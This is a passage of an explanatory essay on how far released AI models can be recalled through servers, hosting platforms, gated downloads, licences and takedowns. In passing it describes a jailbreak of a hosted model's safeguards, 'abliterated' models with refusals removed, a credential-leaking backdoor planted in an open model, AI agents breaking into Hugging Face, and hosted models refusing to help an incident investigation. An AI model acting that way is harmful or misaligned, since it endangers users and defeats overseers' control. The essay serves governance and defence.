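# How far a released AI model can be recalled through hosting platforms and vendor updates

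## What recalling a released AI model means

Recalling a released AI model means taking copies of it out of use or replacing them with corrected copies. The idea comes from physical goods, as when a carmaker finds a faulty brake and asks owners to bring their cars in. How far a model can be recalled depends mostly on where the copies are. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can change it there for everyone who uses it. When other people hold the files, the developer has to go through the websites that distribute them, the companies that run them for customers, and the manufacturers that build them into phones, computers and cars. Some people who have copies deal with none of these.

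### Weights, and the forms in which they travel

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of calculations. The results depend on numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. After training, the weights are a file, often a very large one. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without creating an account, connecting to the internet or telling the developer.

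With a closed model, the developer keeps the model file and lets people send requests to it over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every dealing with it. The term "open-weight" covers less than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. Someone who has a flawed model can therefore run and alter it, but usually cannot retrain it from scratch without the flaw.

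People also change the file after they download it. The most common change is quantisation, a form of compression that stores each weight at lower precision. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At half a byte per weight, it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop, but it loses some accuracy. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted in its 2024 report on widely available weights that quantisation needs no new training data.

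Fine-tuning goes further by continuing a model's training on new material, for example to improve its legal Dutch, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. Developers fine-tune their own models, as OpenAI did when it built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for safety work, from its open-weight gpt-oss models. Others alter the weights to stop a model refusing requests. A search for "abliterated", the usual word for such models, brings up more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, according to CBS News. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

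Each of these versions is a separate file, often under someone else's name, and may well have the original flaw. Recalling "the model" therefore means recalling a family of files.

An on-device model is a weights file that a vendor ships as part of a product, for instance so that a phone can summarise messages without sending them to a server. Although the file is on the user's device, the vendor can usually still update the device's software, and can replace the model in the same way.

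### A correction on the developer's own servers

In June 2026, a closed model went through a near-complete recall. On 9 June, the US developer Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. By its own account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

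The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and users had nothing to install. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

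Anthropic disputes that the finding justified the shutdown, arguing that weaker models could reproduce what the researchers had obtained. That dispute is about whether to recall a model, and the episode is still an unusually clear example of how a recall works. Anthropic describes the repair as a new classifier that runs alongside the model and does not mention new weights. This matters for open weights because someone who runs a downloaded model does not have to run the developer's classifier. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable."

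Once copies of a model have been downloaded, its developer can still publish a corrected file, but each holder decides whether to use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Some businesses want this control, which also lets them keep a model that its developer is trying to recall. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, a contributor's opinion piece, counts it as an advantage that a downloaded model stays fixed until the company using it chooses to change it, because a provider's update can disrupt a workflow that the company has already tested.

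### Withdrawal and recall

European product law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops supply, from recall, which deals with goods already supplied. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses both terms. Point 17 of the official text, the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines withdrawal as a measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being offered on the market. Point 16 defines recall as any measure aimed at returning to the provider, taking out of service, or disabling the use of a system already made available to deployers. Both points are unchanged in the version amended in 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*.

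Both definitions depend on the word "aiming". A measure counts as a recall because of its purpose, even if it reaches only one copy in a hundred, so the legal term alone doesn't show how much a recall achieved.

These definitions don't fit open-weight models exactly. Points 16 and 17 cover AI systems, but a bare weights file is a model, which the Act defines separately (though it does let the Commission order the recall of a general-purpose model). Point 4 also excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity from the term "deployer", so it is unclear how the definitions apply to a hobbyist with a copy at home. Even so, the distinction between stopping further supply (withdrawal) and acting on copies already released (recall) applies easily to models.

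A takedown removes or disables a repository, the page and set of files under which someone publishes a model on a hosting platform. It is a withdrawal because it ends the supply of the model through that repository but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Point 10 treats free supply as making a product available if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The law firm Freshfields, in its summary of the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, lists a public hub or repository among the ways to put a model on the market.

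Switching off a model on the developer's own servers does both at once, because customers never held a copy. Anthropic wrote of "recalling a commercial model", a phrase that fits the Act's definition.

### Five groups of copies

When planning a recall, it helps to sort copies of the model into five groups by who can change or stop them without anyone else's permission.

| Where the copy is | Who controls it | Lever | Kind of measure |
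|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | The developer | Replacement or shutdown | Recall and withdrawal together |
| On an inference provider's servers | The provider | Request, contract or legal order | Recall, if the provider complies |
| On a hosting platform | The repository's owner and the platform | Takedown; limits on who may download | Withdrawal |
| On a user's own or rented machine | The user | Notice, request, licence terms | Recall, if the user cooperates |
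| On a device that a vendor manages | The vendor | Update channel; server-side switch | Recall |

An inference provider is a company that runs a model on its servers and sells access to it. An update channel lets a vendor replace software or models on devices it has already sold. A server-side switch is a setting the vendor changes remotely to turn off a feature without sending new software.

The table sorts individual copies, so one model can appear in several rows. People can download OpenAI's gpt-oss from Hugging Face, run it on their own machines with free programs such as Ollama or llama.cpp, or rent cloud hardware for it. Hugging Face also runs some models so that visitors can use them without downloading them. It is therefore both a hosting platform and an inference provider, and a developer recalling such a model would have to ask it to remove the files and to stop running the model.

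Inference providers need the developer to give them access to a model unless its weights are public. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, for example, it undertook to re-enable access on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer models with public weights to customers, and welcomes the competition because it pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The same competition makes a recall harder, because more companies have to be persuaded to stop offering the model and each has a commercial reason to be the last one that does.

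A model's size affects how its copies divide between the rows. In discussing how well takedown requests and other legal means work, NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial datacentres. A few companies may then account for much of the use. Compression has the opposite effect, because each reduction in size lets the model run on more private machines.

Copies on private machines are the hardest to recall. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so no central site could have recalled it. Licence terms formally bind users, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them, and cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. The remaining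 option is to notify users, which is easier if the download was gated, because users had to create an account and accept terms, and the developer therefore has a list of people to contact.

Comparing the levers requires two more terms. The installed base is all the copies of a model that are in use or ready for use at a given time, including a file on a laptop whose owner has not opened it for a month. It also includes compressed and fine-tuned versions that carry the flaw. Reach is the share of the installed base that a measure disables or replaces. If every inference provider drops a model and nobody else acts, the reach is the providers' share of the copies. A takedown by itself leaves every downloaded copy working and affects only how fast the installed base grows afterward. Any formula for reach must also specify whether it measures copies or use, because one copy on a provider's server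 may serve more people than the copies on ten thousand laptops.

### The claim that open weights "cannot be recalled"

NTIA wrote in 2024 that developers "cannot rescind access to the weights" and that released weights are difficult to "un-release". A year later, Özcan and colleagues wrote that open-weight models "cannot be recalled" and come with "no undo button". A heading in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the sharing of weights as irreversible, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the premise that developers lose control on publication.

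Developers agree that they cannot recall released weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". His statement might be discounted because Anthropic sells access to closed models. It is harder to discount OpenAI, which was releasing its own open weights when it conceded in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it would be unable to add mitigations against determined attackers "or to revoke access".

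The claim is based on how files can be shared. Hugging Face told NTIA that people can pass weights to each other directly, through platforms or by torrent, and this is hard to dispute for a file on a private disk. The claim is therefore true of the fourth group, the copies that users hold, but false of copies on the developer's own servers, even when the same model is also available for download. It is also false of copies on managed devices as long as the vendor, which may not be the developer, keeps a working update channel. Inference providers can switch a model off for all their customers in an afternoon, but the developer cannot do it for them. Amodei's choice of the verb "withdraw" is unfortunate, because withdrawing a model is the one thing a developer can still do on hosting platforms.

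Withdrawing a released model can make it harder for new users to get, though it does not stop anyone who already has the file. GitHub, the code-hosting site, argued to NTIA that anything posted online is obscure by default, and that wide availability depends on platforms where people can find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

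How much the fourth group matters depends on the flaw. If a model can help someone build a weapon, one determined holder is enough to cause harm, and that person has every reason to keep the copy, so reaching most people in the other groups would help little. Other flaws harm the model's own users. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the altered model handed over a project's credentials when triggered. Anyone running such a copy would be glad to replace it but would have trouble finding out about the backdoor, since the researchers think "almost nothing you run today would notice."

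## Arranging a release so that recipients can be reached later

A developer who wants to warn people about a backdoor has to know who has the model, and the easiest time to ask is before they download it. The developer's choices at release largely determine what it can do later about copies on private machines. It can ask users for their names, write duties into the licence, give the file to a small group first, or supply loading software that checks for newer versions.

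### Gated downloads on Hugging Face

Models on Hugging Face are open to any visitor by default, but a developer can gate a model by requiring users to request access. Hugging Face's guide, *Gated models*, describes two modes. With automatic approval, users get the files as soon as they agree to share their username and email address. With manual approval, the developer accepts or rejects each request. In both modes, users must log in, and a script that downloads the files must supply a token, a password-like string tied to a user's account.

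Besides an email address, the developer's form can ask for a company name, a country or an intended use, or include a box to tick. When Meta first released Llama 2, one of its open-weight language models, it made people apply on its own website.

The developer can download the resulting list of access requests at any time. Each entry gives the person's username, full name on the site and email address, the status of the request, and the times of the request and any decision. This is the closest thing an open-weight release has to a carmaker's register of owners, but it has gaps. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so the only contact for a company may be an engineer who has since left. The list does not record whether the person downloaded the files, or which version. With automatic approval, nobody checks the company or country given on the form.

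A developer can also reject any user at any time without notice, including users whom the site approved automatically, and a rejected user cannot apply again. Cancelling an approval instead returns the user to the list of pending requests. In a recall, a developer could switch to manual approval, cancel everyone's access, upload a corrected file and readmit the people who accept new terms. Developers can automate these decisions with a script. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also describes a version for paying organisations in which a decision about one user covers a whole collection of models, which would save time when the same flaw affects several sizes of a model.

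Rejecting a user stops new downloads but doesn't affect a file already on their disk, so revoking access withdraws the model from that one person without recalling their copy.

Whether revoking access disrupts a running service depends on where the service gets its weights. Exoscale, a Swiss cloud company, needs a customer's token only when it imports a gated model. It then works from its own stored copy, so revoking the customer's access later would have no effect there. Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models packaged for companies' own servers, offers packages that don't include the weights but download them at startup, using a token if the model is gated. If the developer has revoked access, the download should fail. This gives the developer some control over these machines, but only at the next restart and only if the customer hasn't saved the weights elsewhere.

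### A barrier and an address book

Developers can use a gate to keep some people out or to record who came in. Automatic approval admits anyone willing to give an email address, but manual approval can be a real check. A member of Stanford's Shah Lab explains in the forum post *Gated Models* that the lab gates its medical models and asks applicants for details such as valid ethics training. Developers who review requests manually do reject some applicants. In August 2026, the user landrock0720 asked Meta to reconsider a rejection for an image-analysis model in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*.

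Rejected and waiting users have other options, however. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for access to several Llama models was advised to use ungated copies, such as those from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. In another thread, *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a user whose request was rejected in under 30 seconds had already switched to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. These are anecdotes, but the workaround they describe is easy and often legal. The licence on the download page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a language model with eight billion weights, lets users redistribute the model as long as they include the licence and credit Meta.

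Download counts roughly indicate how many people bypass the gate. NousResearch's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* is a re-upload of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and its files are listed openly with no access form. The table compares it with Meta's gated pages and with two re-uploads, *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct* and *Llama 3.2 1B*, from Unsloth, the company that the forum users recommended.

| Model | Publisher | Gated by Meta? | Downloads in the previous month | Date in 2026 |
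|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | Yes | 1,566,554 | 26 July |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | Yes | 1,504,603 | 21 August |
| Llama 3 8B | NousResearch | No | 251,431 | 26 August |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Unsloth | No | 390,823 | 24 August |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Unsloth | No | 120,955 | 8 September |

The re-upload of Llama 3 8B, whose page reprints Meta's model card, had about one sixth as many downloads as the original. About 86% of downloads from the two pages came through the gate on the original page, and Meta received no contact details for the other 14%.

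The 86% probably overstates the gate's share of downloads, because it leaves out every other re-upload and every compressed version. Download counts also don't show how many people have the model. A server that fetches the weights each time it starts can add dozens to the count, while a company that downloads once and copies the file to a thousand laptops adds one. Still, most of the downloads on these two pages went through the gate, although an ungated copy was easy to find. Gating is therefore more useful for collecting recipients' contact details than its weakness as a barrier suggests. One ungated copy lets anyone avoid the gate, but the contact list loses only the people who download that copy.

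Screening applicants also conflicts with keeping a contact list. The more applicants a developer rejects, and the longer it keeps the rest waiting, the more of them will look for a re-upload, and the developer will then have no way to write to them. A developer worried about flaws that harm the model's own users should probably choose automatic approval and a short form, because that produces the longest contact list. Screening makes more sense for a model with dangerous capabilities, but it works only until the first approved user publishes a copy.

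A recall also depends on recipients reading the email and replacing the file. Suppose that 86% of holders are on the list, 80% of the emails arrive at an address that someone still reads, and half of those readers replace the file. The recall then succeeds for 0.86 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 34%, of holders. The last two figures are invented to illustrate how a recall can miss most holders even with a good list.

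### Licence terms that act as recall clauses

A licence can put duties on everyone who has the model, including people the developer doesn't know. The clearest attempt at a recall duty is in the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers included CompVis, a German university research group. Clause 7 of CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." The licensor also reserves the right to restrict uses that breach the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically.

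The RAIL Initiative, which promotes this family of licences, traces the clause to BigScience, a research collaboration that built an earlier language model. BigScience had in mind critical failures, in which an unforeseen fault could cause harm and a new version would fix it, but the clause isn't limited to such cases. Some people in the AI community pointed out that it could make users pay to switch to every new version, even a worse one. The machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher then proposed a revised licence, OpenRAIL++-M, which drops the duty to switch. Stability AI, one of the two bodies that govern the original licence, used the revised type for its SDXL 1.0 image model eleven months after the original, as the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2023).

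The original text had other weaknesses as a recall tool. Its copyright grant is "irrevocable", and no clause obliges anyone to delete a copy. The duty to update applies to "the Model", while several other clauses also mention "Derivatives of the Model". People who modify the model may license their version on different terms if they pass on the restrictions on use. The duty to update isn't one of those restrictions, so even the first fine-tuned version can be released without it.

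Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has a much stronger remedy. When the agreement ends, the user must "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials." But Meta may end the agreement only if the user breaks a term, and it ends automatically only if the user sues over intellectual property in the model or its outputs. A defect in the model is not a breach, so someone who has kept to the licence can go on running a faulty Llama 3.1 indefinitely. Meta describes Llama 3.1 as a "static model" and promises later versions of the tuned models as it improves their safety, but the licence doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them.

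Meta's acceptable use policy could also help with notification, because it forbids users to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI system. If Meta announced a serious flaw, a company with a product built on Llama would arguably have to tell its own customers, whom Meta can't contact. News of a recall would then reach people who don't know which model their software uses.

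A better clause could require users to stop running a version within thirty days of a published notice of a critical flaw, and to pass the notice on to anyone they had given a copy. This would address the complaint about endless upgrades and also apply to users who had done nothing wrong.

A licence term on updates would still need a technical way to deliver them and a way to notice breaches. Stable Diffusion's licensor had the right to update the model electronically, but a weights file on someone's disk cannot receive an update. The licensor also can't see which version a laptop is running. The RAIL Initiative's advice on enforcement starts from a breach that somebody has noticed, such as a modified model uploaded without the required restrictions. It advises the developer to write to the user first, complain to the platform if that fails, and go to court only in exceptional cases. This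 process doesn't reach a person who keeps using an old file at home, because nobody else can see the breach.

A licence duty to update would work best on businesses. CompVis' licence counts offering the model as a hosted service as distribution, so inference providers are covered too. A developer can check whether a provider has updated by sending test prompts to its service and looking for signs of the old version. A company with a legal department may comply because it reads its licences. Private users who complied would mostly be people who would have updated anyway.

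### Staged release, signed files and version checks

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group before publishing it more widely. Hugging Face describes early access to research models as a common use of gating. Stable Diffusion seems to have had such a stage. Its earlier terms barred recipients from passing on the weights without the authors' explicit consent. Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* replaced those terms with a public licence that lets anyone redistribute the weights.

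During the first stage, the developer knows almost everyone who has a copy. If 500 testers have the model for eight weeks and one of them finds a flaw in week five, the developer can reach nearly everyone who has a copy with 500 emails. If the flaw turns up in week nine, after publication, those emails may reach only a small fraction of the people who have one. Staging therefore works best for flaws that ordinary use reveals quickly. It helps much less with a backdoor that stays inactive until someone types a particular phrase. A single careless tester can also end the controlled stage early by leaking the model.

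A developer can make the first stage of a release safer by running the model on its own servers and publishing the weights later. Any correction made before the weights are published reaches every user, as Anthropic's did with Fable 5. This approach delays publication, and outside researchers can't examine the weights until the second stage.

A developer can also sign the model file, using a secret key to compute a signature for it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the developer and hasn't been changed. A signature doesn't disable any copies, but in a recall it lets users confirm which version they have and whether a replacement is genuine. Without that check, an attacker could respond to a recall notice by passing off a model with a new backdoor as the corrected version.

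Users need to know whose signature they are checking. The upload of Llama 3 on NousResearch's page is labeled "verified", although Meta didn't upload it. Such a label can show who uploaded the files, but not that Meta approved them. Compressing or fine-tuning a model also changes its weights, so the developer's signature doesn't match the new file. Signing tools for models exist, but none of the sample commands on the page for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B includes a signature check.

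The arrangement closest to a real recall is a version check in the loader, the program that reads the weights into memory and runs them. Each time it started, the loader would consult a published list of withdrawn versions and then warn the user or refuse to run the file. Web browsers similarly use lists to reject revoked security certificates. The check would work only on connected machines whose owners use a standard loader and leave the check on, and it is easy to remove from open-source software.

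Meta's page gives commands for several loading programs, including Transformers, vLLM and SGLang. None of them checks a list of withdrawn versions. Each command names the repository but not a version, so a program that downloads the files again from Hugging Face will get the latest ones Meta has put there. A corrected file could therefore reach some users without their doing anything. However, one of the commands also gives the program access to a folder of earlier downloads, which it can reuse.

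Any such list can miss modified copies. If it identifies each withdrawn file by a fingerprint (a short code computed from the file's contents), a compressed copy has a different fingerprint and passes the check. Hugging Face model pages partly address this with a field where publishers can name the model theirs was made from. Unsloth's page, for example, names Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as the base model. A loader could use this field to warn about every declared descendant of a withdrawn model, but it would miss copies whose publishers left the field empty.

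### Whether a released model should be recallable

Many people who use open weights don't want them to be recallable, for good reasons such as reproducible research. A scientist who reports how a model behaved needs others to be able to run the same weights. If the developer replaces the file under the same name, a later team may get different results without knowing why. Safety researchers may particularly want the faulty version, since they can't study a backdoor in a model that nobody is allowed to keep.

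A developer can recall a model without destroying every copy. It could keep the withdrawn version under a separate version number and approve researchers' access requests manually, much as the Stanford lab does for its medical models. But a developer may be reluctant to give access to people who want to study its mistakes, and one complaint in the Stanford post is that applicants can't see why they were rejected. An independent archive would be a better place to keep withdrawn models.

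Users also value their independence. It lets them keep a version they have tested, and a shutdown like that of Fable 5 can't cut them off if they run downloaded weights on their own machines.

If a flaw harms only the person running the model, a clear warning is enough and that person can decide what to do. Users have a weaker claim to decide for themselves when the harm falls on others, but those who most need stopping are also the most likely to remove a compulsory switch from their software. The switch would therefore add little to a warning where it was most needed, and would take control away from everyone else.

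A remote switch could also be abused. A developer could use it to retire a free model and sell a new one, and a government could order its use against people it dislikes. Intruders could use it too. In July 2026 a system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Hacker News, the agents entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The intrusion would have been far more serious if the site had also controlled a switch for millions of private copies.

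The developer could reduce this danger by keeping its signing key away from the hosting platform, requiring several independent organisations to approve each entry on the list, and making the list public so that abuse would be visible. These measures would not protect users from a government that could compel all of the signers. That is a strong reason to limit version checks to warnings, which leave the model running even if the list is wrong or corrupted.

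The same break-in is the best recent example in favour of open weights. Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the attack, but the leading Western models refused because the material contained real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident" on their own infrastructure, which avoids refusals and keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company.

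The example is a strong argument for running models locally but a weaker one against making them recallable, because the obstacle was the safeguards on hosted models, not a recall. A recallable GLM 5.2 would have worked just as well unless someone had withdrawn it at that moment. Defenders have reason to worry about that, since a model that is good at analysing attacks may also be good at carrying them out, and a developer might withdraw it for that reason. If the developer could only issue a warning and not disable the model, Hugging Face could have read the warning and kept working.

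If a loader checked its model's status with Z.ai at every start, Z.ai could also see who was using the model, which is a privacy concern. Hugging Face could avoid this by downloading the whole list of withdrawn versions and checking its copy of GLM 5.2 against it on its own machines.

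## Removing the model from a hosting platform

When a published model turns out to be faulty, its developer can usually delete the repository within minutes, without asking anyone. Removing a copy that someone else posted takes longer, because the developer has to persuade the platform to act or make a legal claim against the uploader.

### Who can have a repository removed

On Hugging Face, a removal can start in four ways.

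| Who starts it | Grounds needed | What happens first | How the model can come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository's owner | None | The owner deletes the repository or makes it private | The owner publishes it again |
| Hugging Face | A breach of policy, or any concern about the content | Staff remove the content or disable access to it | The owner fixes the problem and staff reinstate it |
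| A copyright holder | Infringement | The holder emails a notice | The uploader sends a counter-notice |
| Any other user | A reason chosen from a short list | A public discussion opens | The model stays up unless the owner or staff act |

Uploading a corrected file over a faulty one leaves the faulty version in the repository's history. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) define a repository as containing the project's files and "the entire revision history", so people can still fetch the faulty version unless the owner also clears it from there. Making the repository private hides everything at once from people outside the owner's organisation.

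The terms also allow Hugging Face to remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive page for the policy dated April 2025, quotes penalties that include removing content, disabling access to it and closing the account. Disabling access is the easiest of these to undo. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, told the owner of a flagged app that the owner could still open and edit it, and that staff would reinstate it once the owner had removed the offending material or added guardrails. The same arrangement would also suit a faulty model whose owner is preparing a fix.

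Ordinary users can report a repository from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide, they choose a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describe the problem, and the site then opens a public discussion. Visitors can read there about flaws that would harm them as users, but if the model is dangerous, the discussion also gives them a reason to download the file before it is removed. The complaint about the app came in a private report, so private reporting is also possible.

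US law gives copyright holders a formal procedure for getting content removed. After a notice, the uploader can send a counter-notice. If it meets the legal requirements, the complainant has "14 U.S. business days to take legal action", after which the content may go back up, according to ConductAtlas.

A developer could use this procedure against a re-upload only if the re-upload infringes something. Reposting Llama 3.1 under the terms of Meta's licence, for example, does not infringe. The developer would then have to rely on the content policy. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reproduces the policy's list of restricted content as of August 2023. The list includes malware, harassment and fraud but has no entry for a model that is merely defective. The closest entry is "content that harms others", which might cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice but would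 be hard to apply to one that is easy to trick.

A platform may also decide that the complainant is wrong. In October 2020 the US recording industry had GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub restored it after a public outcry and legal advice. It also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar claims, as Gorwa and Veale recount.

Hugging Face's public index, *Takedown notices*, lists ten requests between June 2022 and October 2023. One came from Stability AI, one from the image-generation company NovelAI, and one from Meta, over its language model LLaMA. Ten is very few for a site with hundreds of thousands of users, but the index leaves out repositories that their owners deleted, so it is a poor measure of how often models disappear.

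### What stops working

Once an owner deletes a repository, its address returns a 404 "not found" error, and new downloads from that address stop. Outsiders get the same error when a repository is private.

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 image models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the related 2.1 models and a version for filling in parts of an image. One person trying to run the code for a research paper got only an error, and another was halfway through a project. Nobody discussing the disappearance knew whether Stability AI had retracted the models or merely hidden them. One of them soon posted a script that downloaded four of the missing models, about 101 gigabytes in all, from other people's re-uploads.

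The takedown stopped downloads from the official page, but it also sent people to copies from uploaders they knew nothing about. Stability AI could have reached these users most easily, since they were looking at its page. If there was a safety reason for the removal, the company could have explained it in a short notice at that address, but visitors saw an error with no explanation.

As with revoked access to a gated model, a running program or automated pipeline fails only when it next tries to download the weights. An automated pipeline is a chain of programs that fetches, tests and installs a model without anyone watching. Many businesses also pin a model, meaning their code names the exact version to load. If that version is already on the machine, its behaviour doesn't change.

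A takedown can therefore act as an accidental recall for a service that keeps no copy of the model. But nobody controls when the service fails, which may be weeks later, and its operators may respond by finding a re-upload.

Even when an owner deletes their entire account, Hugging Face commits only to making reasonable efforts to delete the owner's repositories within 90 days, and says it will not delete copies made by other users. Anyone who makes a repository public also grants every user an irrevocable licence to reproduce and distribute its contents through the site's features.

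Catalogues run by other companies can also keep listing the model. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) checked the catalogue of Vertex AI, Google's service for running models in its cloud. They found models that Google still marked as ready to deploy although the publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. A developer withdrawing a model would have to contact the operator of each catalogue.

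### Two withdrawals by Microsoft

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model they claimed was among the most powerful open models so far, and deleted it a few hours later. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, which cites The Information, the researchers had accidentally missed the "toxicity testing" required for a release. By the time they deleted the model, several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face.

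GitHub and Hugging Face could have taken down the re-uploads of WizardLM-2, but not the copies on private disks. 404 Media's conclusion that the model could now effectively never be removed from the internet is therefore right only about the private copies. Microsoft would have had a weak case for asking the platforms to remove the re-uploads, because it had found a gap in its own procedure, and an untested model may turn out to be no worse than its rivals. People who reposted the model had little reason to think they were doing harm.

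Acting within hours was fast by normal standards but still too slow. If each person who downloads a model has a 1% chance of reposting it, the chance that at least one person has done so after *n* downloads is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% after ten downloads, 63% after a hundred and 95% after three hundred. The 1% is invented, and real decisions aren't independent, since news of a deletion prompts more people to repost, so this is only a rough guide to the time available. Meta's page for Llama 3.1 8B recorded roughly 2,100 downloads an hour in the summer of 2026, and at that rate three hundred downloads take less than ten minutes.

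Microsoft removed Mage-Flow, an image generator with four billion weights, in much the same way in 2026. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, from the news digest Daily News, reports that the official pages for the model and its Turbo and Edit versions return 404 errors. It gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether Microsoft had found a fault.

Third-party conversions of Mage-Flow stayed online, including compressed copies and a version for Apple computers. Other publishers had made these in the ordinary course of using the model, before it was removed, whereas people had to rush to repost WizardLM-2. Microsoft had also released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy and modify it as long as they keep the licence notice, so Microsoft has no obvious copyright claim against those pages. Users responded to the removal by sharing alternative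 copies and advising one another to back up the code that was still on GitHub.

Advance warning of a removal can give users time to move the models elsewhere. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Its users organised an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they moved the banned models to Hugging Face.

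The developer of a dangerous model should therefore delete it before explaining why. If a flaw mainly threatens the people running the model, publishing the warning and the corrected file together makes more sense.

### How fast a platform has to act

A platform can't remove a harmful repository until somebody notices it, and a repository can spread widely before then. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and hides personal details in text. An impostor soon published a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main change was an instruction to run a small program, which on Windows machines fetched malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

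The security company HiddenLayer found the malicious code on 7 May. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says that the repository had reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads in under 18 hours, a number the company considers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two predictable patterns, such as a first name and a surname followed by three digits.

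Nobody knows how many downloads were genuine. If one in a hundred was, there were about 2,400 genuine downloads, or more than two a minute. The fake downloads made the repository look trustworthy and pushed it up a list that real people browse.

Hugging Face seems to have acted quickly once it knew about the repository. HiddenLayer's first warning, dated 7 May, described the repository as still online, and an update early the next day reported its removal. Six other repositories took much longer to detect. A different account had uploaded them on 24 April with nearly the same malicious program, under names that borrowed from well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. They had been online for thirteen days when HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter, and HiddenLayer found them only by following the accounts that had promoted the fake.

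The removal did not help people who had already run the program. HiddenLayer advised them to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and change every password stored on it. A fault in a model's weights usually causes harm more gradually, so a takedown after 18 hours could still prevent much of it. But such a fault is also harder to find, because nobody can spot a backdoor by reading billions of weights the way HiddenLayer could read the malicious program line by line.

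### How a platform uses its discretion

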